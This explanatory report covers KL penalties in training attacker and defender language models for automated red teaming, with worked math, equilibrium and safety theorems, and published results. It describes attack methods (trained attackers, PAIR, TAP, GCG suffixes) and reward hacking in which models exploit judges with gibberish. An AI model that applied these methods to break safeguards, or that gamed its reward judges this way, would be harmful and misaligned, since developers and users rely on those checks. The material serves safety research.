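# KL penalties toward a reference model in attacker and defender training for language models

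## Two models trained against each other, and the charge for leaving a reference model

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it produce harmful or wrong output, so that its developers can fix the fault before users encounter it. Human testers did this first. In automated red teaming, a second language model, the attacker, writes the prompts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward instead of by worked examples) improves its attacks. The model under attack is the defender. Some researchers keep the defender frozen, in which case they also call it the target. Others train it alongside the attacker to resist its prompts.

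Training for reward alone can make either model produce unreadable text or lose earlier abilities. The usual way to limit this is to include a KL penalty in the training objective. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model.

### One round of training

A round starts with a seed request from a dataset. The request is either harmful or only looks harmful. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples a request for a program that deletes government files and a request for one that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed into a prompt that is meant to mislead the defender while keeping the seed's purpose, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, then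 evaluates the exchange, and its verdict becomes the reward. An update to one or both models makes outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable.

In Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, the attacker wins points when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The defender's score from the exchange is the negative of the attacker's, so that part of the game is zero-sum. The game includes harmless seed prompts because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything.

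Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a model that can write harmful attacks under the right instructions is therefore an unsafe defender, so they train two separate models at the same time. Their attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better of two candidates because language models compare candidates more reliably than they score them individually.

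A third arrangement is to train the two models in turns. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) update one model for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then switch. Their method makes several attempts at each seed and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so a group whose attempts all score the same provides no training signal. For that reason, they first train the attacker alone. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones.

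### Policies, KL divergence and perplexity

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the text so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the texts it may produce in a given context. The attacker's context is its instructions and the seed, and the defender's is the attacker's prompt. The reference model is usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts, as Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*.

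KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference π_ref in a context x:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over texts y sampled from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The log ratio is positive for texts that training has made more likely and negative for texts it has made less likely. Its average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

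Take a vocabulary of three tokens and texts of a single token, with natural logarithms:

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log ratio | Trained probability × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.470 | +0.376 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.099 | −0.110 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of about 0.197. If further training made the policy produce only token a, the divergence would be log(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the policy produced only c, the token least likely under the reference, the divergence would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61, and it would be 6.9 if the reference had given c a probability of only 0.001. The order of the two distributions also matters. Averaging over the reference's samples instead of the policy's gives 0.233 in the example. The penalty in attacker and defender training averages over the policy's samples,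 so it depends on the texts the trained model tends to write.

The perplexity of a single text under a single model is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity of the text is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is usually low for fluent sentences and very high for random strings.

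The two measures are related, because KL divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of −log π_ref(y|x)) − (average of −log π(y|x))

The first part measures how surprising the policy's texts are to the reference model, and perplexity is computed from the same quantity. The second is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. In the table's example the two parts are 0.836 and 0.639. A KL penalty therefore penalizes both unlikely text and narrow output in a single number, which explains much of the disagreement about what it is for.

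### The penalized objective

Write A for the attacker and D for the defender, s for the seed, x for the attack prompt and y for the response. In the formulation of Paulus and colleagues, each player has its own reward and its own frozen reference:

Attacker: maximize the average of R_A − β · log( A(x|s) / A_ref(x|s) )

Defender: maximize the average of R_D − β · log( D(y|x) / D_ref(y|x) )

The averages run over seeds from the dataset, prompts that the attacker samples and responses that the defender samples. Since the average log ratio is the KL divergence, each line is expected reward minus β times KL. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a change that adds one unit of divergence improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than 0.1. At β = 0 the reference has no influence, and a very large β keeps the model close to where it started. For any β in between, the best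 policy is the reference distribution reweighted toward high-reward texts by a known formula.

Liu and colleagues subtract the log ratio from the reward at each token, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues add an estimate of the divergence to the training loss. Because implementations differ in this way, the same β may not have the same effect in two systems.

In the defender's objective, the attacker supplies the prompt x, so the penalty measures how far the defender's answers to attack prompts have moved from the reference model's. It misses changes in the defender's answers to ordinary requests, such as long division or cover letters, unless the training mix also includes such requests.

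### What goes wrong without a penalty

An attacker trained on reward alone tends to fail in two ways. One is that it produces gibberish, such as random tokens or broken grammar, that still earns reward. The judge learned its task mostly from ordinary text, so its verdicts on anything else are unreliable, and reinforcement learning in effect searches for whatever the judge overrates.

In an experiment outside red teaming, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue book excerpts in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model continued every excerpt shown in the paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with the same string of disconnected words, and the classifier rated the results 99.97% positive. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward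 models can still score optimized gibberish above good answers, although they give random tokens low scores. The same problem can arise in attacker training, so *David vs. Goliath* (2026) includes a separate penalty on incoherent attack text, which can confuse the judge.

The defender can also produce gibberish. Paulus and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game, an attacker succeeds if it merely gets the defender to do this, since gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They therefore reward the attacker instead for eliciting a compliant answer on a harmful seed or a deflection on a harmless one, so gibberish earns it no reward in either case.

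The other failure is mode collapse, in which the attacker converges on one or a few successful prompts. This can happen even with a faultless judge. If a single prompt earns the highest reward, a policy that always writes it maximizes expected reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the unpenalized optimum as a minimal-entropy model that produces a small set of top-scoring sequences. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, each update reinforces them, and the attacker never tries equally good alternatives. Testers then learn of only a few weaknesses, and a defender in joint training practices against only a few attacks.

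The two failures can occur together or separately. Ziegler and colleagues' model had both, since it always wrote the same nonsense. When they added an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading out the output distribution and uses no reference model, the strings varied somewhat but remained gibberish. A collapsed attacker may instead write good English. Bullwinkel and colleagues include a KL term in training, and their attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, so a KL penalty does not guarantee variety.

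A defender's reward covers safety, and perhaps helpfulness, only on the prompts in the game, so an update can damage its knowledge, reasoning or conversational skill on other prompts without lowering the reward. Liu and colleagues report that training on the game's reward alone produced safe models that seldom refused harmless requests, but that it could make open-ended conversation worse. In the comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Self-RedTeam defender scored 80.0% on ARC-Challenge, a test of science reasoning, down from 89.9% before training, while their own defenders stayed at about 90%. Both systems use the penalty, and they differ in too many respects for the gap to reveal much about its effect. The comparison does show that training can cause this kind of loss and that some training recipes avoid it.

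### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty predates red teaming. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, froze a copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to reward following the rules of music theory. A version trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The versions tied to the prior stayed closer to real melodies. In a second experiment, on molecules, the model exploited the reward by repeating a single symbol, and the researchers had to add more penalties by hand.

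Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a large pretrained language model, GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human comparisons. They argued that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the model in the range where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because they asked human raters to judge style and relied on the penalty to maintain coherence and topic.

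Researchers who train attackers have taken up these reasons separately. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to draw offensive replies from a chatbot and added the penalty to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-reward output. They relied on starting from a pretrained model to keep its language well-formed. The attacker was most effective at the weakest penalty they used, where 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Two years later, Hong and colleagues described the same term as a way to keep the text close to natural language and avoid gibberish. Paulus and colleagues give the related reason that staying within human-readable text makes the search more tractable.

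Each account focuses on one of the two terms in the KL divergence. A single coefficient, β, weights both terms, so a researcher who raises it to get more varied attacks also gets attacks that read more like the reference model's ordinary output.

### What researchers dispute

Because of this coupling, researchers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty to keep the attacker close to a reference model at all. Paulus and colleagues use one and accept that their defender learns to resist only natural-language attacks. They leave unreadable attacks to classifiers that flag high perplexity. Hong and colleagues also keep the penalty but warn against relying on it. A larger β made their attacks more varied but much less effective, because it tied the attacker to a reference model that may have no aptitude for attack.

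Removing or weakening the KL penalty raises the question of what should replace it. A direct penalty on unreadable text addresses gibberish but does nothing to stop the model from collapsing onto a few kinds of output. Rewards for novelty address collapse but not gibberish, because nonsense can also be novel.

For the defender, the disagreement is mainly about which prompts the KL penalty should apply to. Applying it to attack prompts penalizes the changes that safety training should bring about, and may leave the defender's answers to ordinary requests, where users would notice a loss, unmeasured. Liu and colleagues optionally mix in supervised training on answers distilled from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. Researchers still dispute whether a KL penalty on ordinary prompts would protect general ability better than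 either method, and how much it would reduce robustness.

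## What the penalty does to the best attacker and the best defender

The penalized objective has an exact solution. In any context, the best policy's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the text's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula can be used to calculate how large β must be to keep an attacker away from gibberish, and how much unsafe behavior a penalized defender retains. It also bears on the theoretical claims that, in joint training, penalties on both players give the game a single equilibrium and that the defender at an equilibrium is safe on every prompt.

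### The reference distribution, reweighted by reward

Fix a context and write R(y) for the reward of a text y. The task is to choose probabilities π(y), which must sum to one, so as to maximize

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

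R(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every text, the reward minus β times the log ratio must also be the same for every text. Tang and colleagues call this property generation consistency. If one text offered more reward after its charge than another, shifting a little probability toward it would improve the objective, so the policy could not yet be the best one. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

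π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x,y) / β ) over all possible texts.

In the earlier three-token example, the reference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If c earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the optimum at β = 1 raises c to 0.40 and lowers a and b to 0.37 and 0.22. At β = 0.1, c rises to 0.9998. In both cases a and b keep their ratio of five to three because they have the same reward.

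To compare two texts, it is easier to drop the normalizer and work with log odds:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( R(y₁) − R(y₂) ) / β

This has the form of Bayes' rule, in which the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds before it plus the strength of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley build on that similarity in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, where the reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. For an attacker facing a judge that only passes or fails each attempt, the posterior at a small β is close to the reference attacker's distribution of prompts, restricted to those that work.

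The Bayesian reading usefully separates two kinds of failure. The reward, the reference or β can make the target distribution a bad one, or training can fail to reach a good target. The paper says that its account so far offers little help in choosing β. The account also doesn't explain why, in training from human feedback, expected reward has been observed to grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

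An exact identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) connects the two kinds of failure to the objective. The best attainable value is β · log Z, and any other policy π falls short of it by

β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The shortfall is zero only at π*, so the optimum is unique. The identity also shows how far a policy with a nearly optimal score can be from π*, which matters for trained models.

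### A fluent attack and a gibberish one

Suppose an attacker can write a fluent prompt with a reference log probability of −40 and a reward of 0.5, or a gibberish prompt with a log probability of −120 and a reward of 0.9. If both are 20 tokens long, their perplexities under the reference model are about 7 and 403. The best attacker is more likely to write the gibberish prompt than the fluent one only if the gibberish prompt's reward advantage, 0.4/β, exceeds its deficit of 80 in reference log probability, which requires β to be below 0.4/80 = 0.005.

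| β | Reward advantage of gibberish, 0.4/β | Log odds of gibberish | Outcome at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | −76 | fluent prompt more likely by a factor of 10³³ |
| 0.01 | 40 | −40 | fluent prompt more likely by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.005 | 80 | 0 | equally likely |
| 0.004 | 100 | +20 | gibberish more likely by a factor of 5 × 10⁸ |

The switch from fluent prompts to gibberish is abrupt. At β = 0.0055 the fluent prompt is still about 1,400 times as likely as the gibberish, but at β = 0.0045 the gibberish is about 7,300 times as likely as the fluent prompt. A researcher who lowers β to find stronger attacks may see little gibberish until β is close to the threshold.

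The comparison of two single prompts leaves out how many prompts of each kind there are. The penalty's effect depends on the total reference probability of a class of texts with similar rewards. An ordinary 60-token English prompt can also have a log probability of −120, but the penalty does not rule out long prompts, because the reference model spreads a substantial total probability over an enormous number of them. If the reference attacker nearly always writes fluent attacks, and writes exploitable gibberish of any sort with a total probability of e⁻⁴⁰, the threshold in the example rises from 0.005 to 0.4/40 = 0.01.

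### A defender that inherits weak spots

If the defender earns +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, the rewards differ by 2, so the optimal defender's odds of an unsafe answer are the reference model's odds times exp(−2/β). That factor is 0.135 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at β = 0.1.

| Reference model's probability of an unsafe answer | Optimal defender, β = 1 | Optimal defender, β = 0.1 |
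|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.000000002% |
| 50% | 12% | 0.0000002% |
| 99% | 93% | 0.00002% |
| 99.9999% | 99.9993% | 0.2% |
| 99.9999999% | nearly 100% | 67% |

At β = 1, the defender still gives an unsafe answer more often than not on any prompt where the reference model complies more than about 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so only on prompts where the reference model gives a safe answer less than about twice in a billion attempts.

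Because the factor is the same for every prompt, the optimal defender ranks prompts by danger exactly as the reference model does. The prompts most likely to beat it are therefore those on which the reference model was almost certain to comply. If the attacker's reward is likewise +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, and its β is also 0.1, its optimal policy multiplies the probability of a prompt that succeeds, relative to one that fails, by up to e²⁰, about 485 million. The attacker would then write successful prompts often, even if the reference attacker almost never did.

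In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) attribute part of the weakness of safety-trained models to the KL penalty. They argue that attackers will always be able to get past the usual safety training because it does not concentrate the model's answers on the safe ones. They assume that safety training leaves in place the harmful answers learned in pretraining. The penalty gives a reason to expect this, since any answer the reference model could give to a harmful prompt keeps a nonzero probability. Their remedy, E-RLHF, keeps the penalty but evaluates the reference model on a safer version of the harmful prompt. In the table's terms, if the safer wording lowers the reference model's chance of an unsafe answer from 99% to 1%, the optimal model's chance at β = 1 falls from 93% to 0.14%. In their experiments, E-RLHF made models safer than the standard objective did on AdvBench and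 HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with no loss on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality.

The same β restrains the attacker far more than the defender. A defender whose reference gives safe answers 1% of the time can become entirely safe with a KL divergence of log(100), or 4.6. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46, far less than the nearly 2 units of reward it gains. An attacker that always writes the gibberish prompt from the earlier example has a divergence of 120, so even at β = 0.01 its penalty is 1.2, more than its whole reward of 0.9. A moderate β can therefore let the defender learn to refuse while keeping the attacker's prompts readable.

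### Why trained models stop short of the optimum

These calculations describe the best possible policies, which training may not reach. One reason, noted in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, is that the optimal policy π* may lie outside the set of distributions that a language model can express. Training then favors the closest distribution the model can express, as measured by KL(π ‖ π*). This measure averages over the policy's own samples, so it penalizes the policy much more for producing texts that π* excludes than for leaving out texts that π* includes.

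*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this can matter in experiments with bigram policies, which choose each token based only on the one before it. The policies were rewarded for valid outputs. With eight random base models and β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time on average, but their entropy fell to 0.23. Their total variation distance from the target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70, although another bigram policy came within 0.36. A third bigram policy was much closer to the target in KL divergence averaged over the target's samples (0.95 against 5.86), but only 43% of its outputs were valid. When β is 0.02, losing 57% of the reward lowers the objective as much as adding about 28 units of divergence, so the collapsed policy scores higher. These are toy models, but the mechanism does not depend on their size,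 and it is one explanation of how an attacker can collapse despite a KL penalty.

A policy can also be far from the optimum because training ends too soon. By the identity above, a run that stops 0.05 short of the best value at β = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 5 from the optimum. A policy that always writes the same prompt has about this divergence if the optimum gives that prompt a probability of 0.7%. At β = 0.1, the same shortfall corresponds to a divergence of 0.5. With a small β, a varied attacker and a collapsed one therefore score nearly the same on the objective, as long as both succeed.

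Reinforcement learning also depends on which texts are sampled. A prompt with a reference log probability of −120 will not come up by chance, however high its reward, so an attacker can reach it only through a series of intermediate prompts that also earn reward. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues where every text had its own adjustable probability, the usual KL-penalized update failed to converge to the optimum when the texts were sampled from the reference model instead of the current policy.

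Stopping training early also keeps a model near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as an implicit form of KL regularization, and reports work by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty gave a higher measured reward at a given KL distance but no higher true reward. The paper treats the Bayesian result as a limit that only suggests what happens in practice. Self-RedTeam's training stops at step 200 of a 300-step schedule, so the model's distance from the reference depends on the number and size of its updates as well as on β.

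### One equilibrium for two penalized players

So far each player has faced a fixed opponent. In joint training, each player's reward depends on the other's policy, so the natural counterpart of an optimum is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can improve its own objective by changing only its own policy. Paulus and colleagues argue that their game, AdvGame, has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

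Their argument starts with the defender. For a given attack prompt, the attacker's policy determines how often the prompt arrives but has no influence on which answer to it is best. The defender's problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each prompt. Expected reward is linear in the defender's probabilities, and subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave, which means that it curves downward everywhere and has a single peak. The peak is the reweighted reference distribution. The attacker's problem splits in the same way by seed. Against the optimal defender D*, and with β in both roles, its only solution is

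A*(x|s) = A_ref(x|s) · exp( average of R_A over D*'s answers to x, divided by β ) / Z(s)

The pair (A*, D*) is then the unique equilibrium.

This depends on both penalties. Without the defender's, two refusals with equal rewards would be equally good in any mixture, so there would be many best defenders. Without the attacker's, some prompts might never occur, and the defender could answer those in any way without lowering its objective. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to models that grade steps of reasoning, states that if the reference gives every action a nonzero probability, so does the penalized optimum. This ensures that every prompt can occur. The paper infers that the policy cannot collapse, but a policy that puts a probability of only e⁻⁴⁰ on all alternatives to one prompt has collapsed for practical purposes, even though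 that probability is nonzero. AdvGame is also an exception for prompts that change the meaning of the seed, because it gives them infinitely negative reward and therefore zero probability.

The uniqueness argument assumes tabular policies, in which training can adjust the probability of each response to each prompt independently. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others, and the objective is not concave in the network's weights. Training can therefore converge to a point other than the equilibrium, or fail to converge.

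A second assumption in the derivation is that the optimal defender knows the seed and whether it was harmful. The trained defender sees only the attack prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues point out, must infer the rest. This affects their argument more than they suggest, because the inference depends on the attacker.

Suppose the attacker derives the same prompt from a harmful seed a fraction p of the time and from a harmless one otherwise. Let complying earn +1 on a harmless seed and −1 on a harmful one, and let deflecting earn the reverse. On average, complying then earns 2 − 4p more than deflecting. With β = 0.1, the best defender multiplies the reference model's odds of complying by about 55 if p is 0.4, and divides them by about 55 if p is 0.6. The best answer to the same prompt therefore depends on p, so the defender's problem can no longer be solved separately from the attacker's.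 There may still be only one equilibrium, but the argument does not establish this for the defender that Paulus and colleagues train.

### Self-RedTeam's safety theorem

A single equilibrium need not be a safe one. Liu and colleagues address safety directly in their Theorem 1, which holds that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. Their idealized game is zero-sum. An unsafe response scores −1 for the defender and a safe one between 0 and 1, while a bare refusal scores 0. The proof is by contradiction:

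1. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀.
2. An attacker that always sends x₀ would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well as any alternative, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything scores at least 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender could therefore improve by switching to blanket refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

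The proof covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could start sending them at no cost.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. If a defender that samples its answers responds to x₀ unsafely 40% of the time, scoring −1, and earns +1 the rest of the time, its average score there is +0.2. The attacker then has no reason to send x₀ if other prompts already hold the defender to 0.2 or less. Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best response to every possible prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. If each prompt has at least one safe fallback answer, such as a refusal, a defender that meets this requirement never answers unsafely, because shifting probability from an unsafe answer to the fallback would raise its score.

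Both teams train with a KL penalty, but neither theorem accounts for it. This directly affects the stricter theorem, because with a penalty the best response to each prompt is the reweighted reference distribution. That distribution gives every unsafe answer the reference model could produce a probability that may be tiny but is above zero for any positive β.

### The theorem with a penalty on the defender

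The KL penalty weakens the step in the proof of Theorem 1 where the defender switches to blanket refusal. The switch previously carried no penalty, but it now carries one equal to β times the KL divergence of the refusing policy from the reference. The bound below is original to this report and repeats Liu and colleagues' proof with this term included.

Let unsafe answers score −1 and safe ones 0, so that the defender's average reward is minus its probability of an unsafe answer. Write u(x) for that probability on a prompt x at equilibrium, and U for its average over the prompts that the equilibrium attacker sends. Let K be the KL divergence of the refusing policy from the reference, averaged over the same prompts. Since the equilibrium defender D* cannot gain by switching to refusal,

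−U − β · KL(D* ‖ D_ref) ≥ 0 − β · K

The divergence on the left is never negative, so U ≤ β · K. An attacker without a penalty cannot gain by always sending some other prompt x₀, so u(x₀) ≤ U. Together these give

u(x₀) ≤ β · K for every prompt x₀

At β = 0 this is the original result, with no unsafe answers, provided that K is finite. For positive β, the guarantee is weaker the less likely refusal is under the reference model. If the refusing policy always gives one fixed sentence with a reference log probability of −20, then K is 20, and the bound is 20% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the bound is 200%, which constrains nothing.

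A better comparison policy is the reference model restricted to its safe answers. Its divergence from the reference model on a prompt is log(1/q), where q is the reference model's probability of answering safely. If q is 1% on the attacker's prompts, K is 4.6 and the bound is 4.6% at β = 0.01, or 46% at β = 0.1. If q is one in a million, the bounds rise to 14% and 138%. The attacker thus loosens the guarantee by finding prompts that the reference model hardly ever answers safely, which is also what made it effective in the worked example.

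The bound is loose. For q = 1% and β = 0.1, the exact formula gives the optimal defender an unsafe probability of about 0.45%, a hundredth of the bound. However, the bound covers all prompts, while the formula covers only those the attacker sends, because the defender's objective does not determine its answers to the others.

When Liu and colleagues discuss how far their theorem applies to the system they train, they consider only the extra rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's intent. They treat these as constraints on which policies are allowed, and argue that a large enough weight on them approximates a constrained game in which the theorem still holds. One of their example constraints forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. Blanket refusal breaks this constraint, so the proof would need another permitted policy that is safe on every prompt. The approach does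 not carry over to the KL penalty, because increasing β without limit does more than enforce a rule such as correct formatting; it turns the defender into the reference model, including any unsafe behavior that model has.

### Whether a penalized attacker still covers every prompt

The bound extends to every prompt only because the attacker can switch to any prompt for free. In AdvGame and Self-RedTeam the attacker also pays a penalty. For an attacker working from a single seed, always sending x₀ costs β · log(1/A_ref(x₀)), and the same reasoning gives

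u(x₀) ≤ β · K + β · log( 1 / A_ref(x₀) )

The second term grows as the prompt becomes less likely under the reference attacker. At β = 0.01, it adds 40 percentage points for the fluent prompt with a log probability of −40. It adds 120 for the gibberish prompt at −120, so the guarantee for that prompt is empty. The term is smaller for the average over a class of prompts than for a single prompt in that class. If the reference attacker writes some type of attack once in a million attempts, the term for the average over that type is 14 points at β = 0.01 and 138 at β = 0.1. The attacker's incentives alone therefore give a useful guarantee only for the kinds of prompts that the reference attacker is reasonably likely to write, rather than for every prompt.

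The attacker's penalty also keeps every prompt in the defender's objective, provided the reference attacker gives every prompt some probability, because the penalized attacker then does too. At an exact equilibrium with tabular policies and a reward that depends only on the prompt and the answer, the defender therefore gives its best penalized response on every prompt, and the formula replaces the bound. With a reward of −1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones, the odds of an unsafe answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(−1/β), on gibberish as well as on fluent text. This justifies the phrase "every prompt" for the reduction in odds, but not for safety.

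No training run has this property, because a prompt with nonzero probability affects training only if the attacker generates it. Self-RedTeam draws on 26,000 seed prompts and gives half of them to the attacker to rewrite, once each. A type of attack that the attacker writes less than once in 13,000 attempts will probably never appear, and the defender's answers to it will depend on how well training on other prompts generalizes.

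Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, which also suggests that the penalty is not what limits that system's safety. If safe and unsafe answers differ by one unit of reward, the optimal defender would divide the reference model's odds of an unsafe answer by e¹⁰⁰, leaving almost nothing for an attacker to find. Their trained defenders still gave harmful answers to some of the attacks in every adversarial benchmark, more likely because the trained models fell short of the optimum than because the optimum itself is unsafe.

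## The case for keeping the attacker close to a language model

A KL penalty lowers the attacker's reward somewhat, but researchers who use one give two main reasons. Readable prompts give developers more useful information about how a model fails, and reinforcement learning finds them more easily than arbitrary strings.

### Failures that users might meet

Perez and colleagues wanted test prompts in well-formed natural language so that the failures they found would resemble those users may encounter. Earlier automated searches had often produced strings that nobody would type. Such a string shows that a model can fail, but developers learn little from it about which conversations will go wrong or what to change.

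Developers can group readable failures by topic. Perez and colleagues took about 18,000 questions that had drawn offensive replies from a chatbot and sorted them into 100 clusters, using the average of each question's word vectors (lists of numbers that are closer together for words with similar meanings). Questions in one cluster invited the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, and it went along with the premise. They suggested adding examples of a speaker rejecting the other's premise to the chatbot's training data or instructions. They also looked for phrases that often appeared in the offensive replies. One phrase led them to a joke about dyslexic people that occurs 546 times in the training corpus, which developers could remove before training the next version.

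A classifier rated 2.3% of the questions generated by simple prompting as offensive, and at most 19.5% of those generated by reinforcement learning, compared with 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries. The automated attacker was therefore better suited to finding failures that a polite user could trigger by accident.

The realism argument applies to people who write their own prompts. But someone who wants to misuse a model can also paste in an unreadable string that another person found, and Perez and colleagues point out that an adversary needs only one successful attack. Tests with readable prompts don't measure that risk.

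### A smaller space to search

Paulus and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps the attacker within the "comparably low-dimensional subspace of human-readable text", which makes the optimization more tractable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If a language model's own texts have an average perplexity of 20, most of its 20-token outputs fall among very roughly 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of them. That is still too many to try individually, but an update that makes one persuasive framing more probable tends to do the same for its paraphrases, so the attacker can learn from a small sample.

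The argument applies to methods that learn by sampling. GCG is an attack that instead uses the defender's gradients to choose tokens. It searches the larger space successfully, but the suffixes it produces are usually unreadable. Paulus and colleagues compared GCG with their trained attacker and with PAIR and TAP. Their attacker wrote ten prompts per request without seeing the defender's answers, while PAIR and TAP use a language model that keeps revising its prompts in response to those answers. The figures below are attack success rates on HarmBench against models without extra safety training.

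| Attack | Readable prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, β = 0.1 | yes | 55.6% | 34.4% |
| PAIR | yes | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| TAP | yes | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| GCG | usually no | 61.6% | 42.8% |

On Qwen, the attacker came within six points of GCG despite its KL penalty. It did worse on Llama, where it fell behind PAIR and TAP. Those methods also write readable prompts, so readability cannot explain that gap.

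### The experiment with a 280-billion-parameter chatbot

The best-known evidence on the size of the attacker's penalty comes from Perez and colleagues. They used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, as both attacker and target, and instructed the target to act as a chatbot. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, labeled each reply as offensive or not.

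The researchers first prompted the attacker with the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and sampled half a million different questions. These zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. In a few-shot version, they added five earlier questions to the prompt, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies. Separately, they fine-tuned the attacker on 90% of the successful zero-shot questions and kept the rest for validation.

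Reinforcement learning started from this fine-tuned attacker. The algorithm was advantage actor-critic, in which a second output of the network (the critic) predicts the reward, and the update depends on how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive, and any text without a question mark scored −3. The quantity to minimize was

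α · (KL divergence from the fine-tuned attacker) + (1 − α) · (actor-critic loss)

α also scales down the reward term, so its values are not directly comparable with those of β. The researchers tried α values of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The results below include human-written questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so higher values mean more repetition.

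| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned attacker (the reference) | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
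| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

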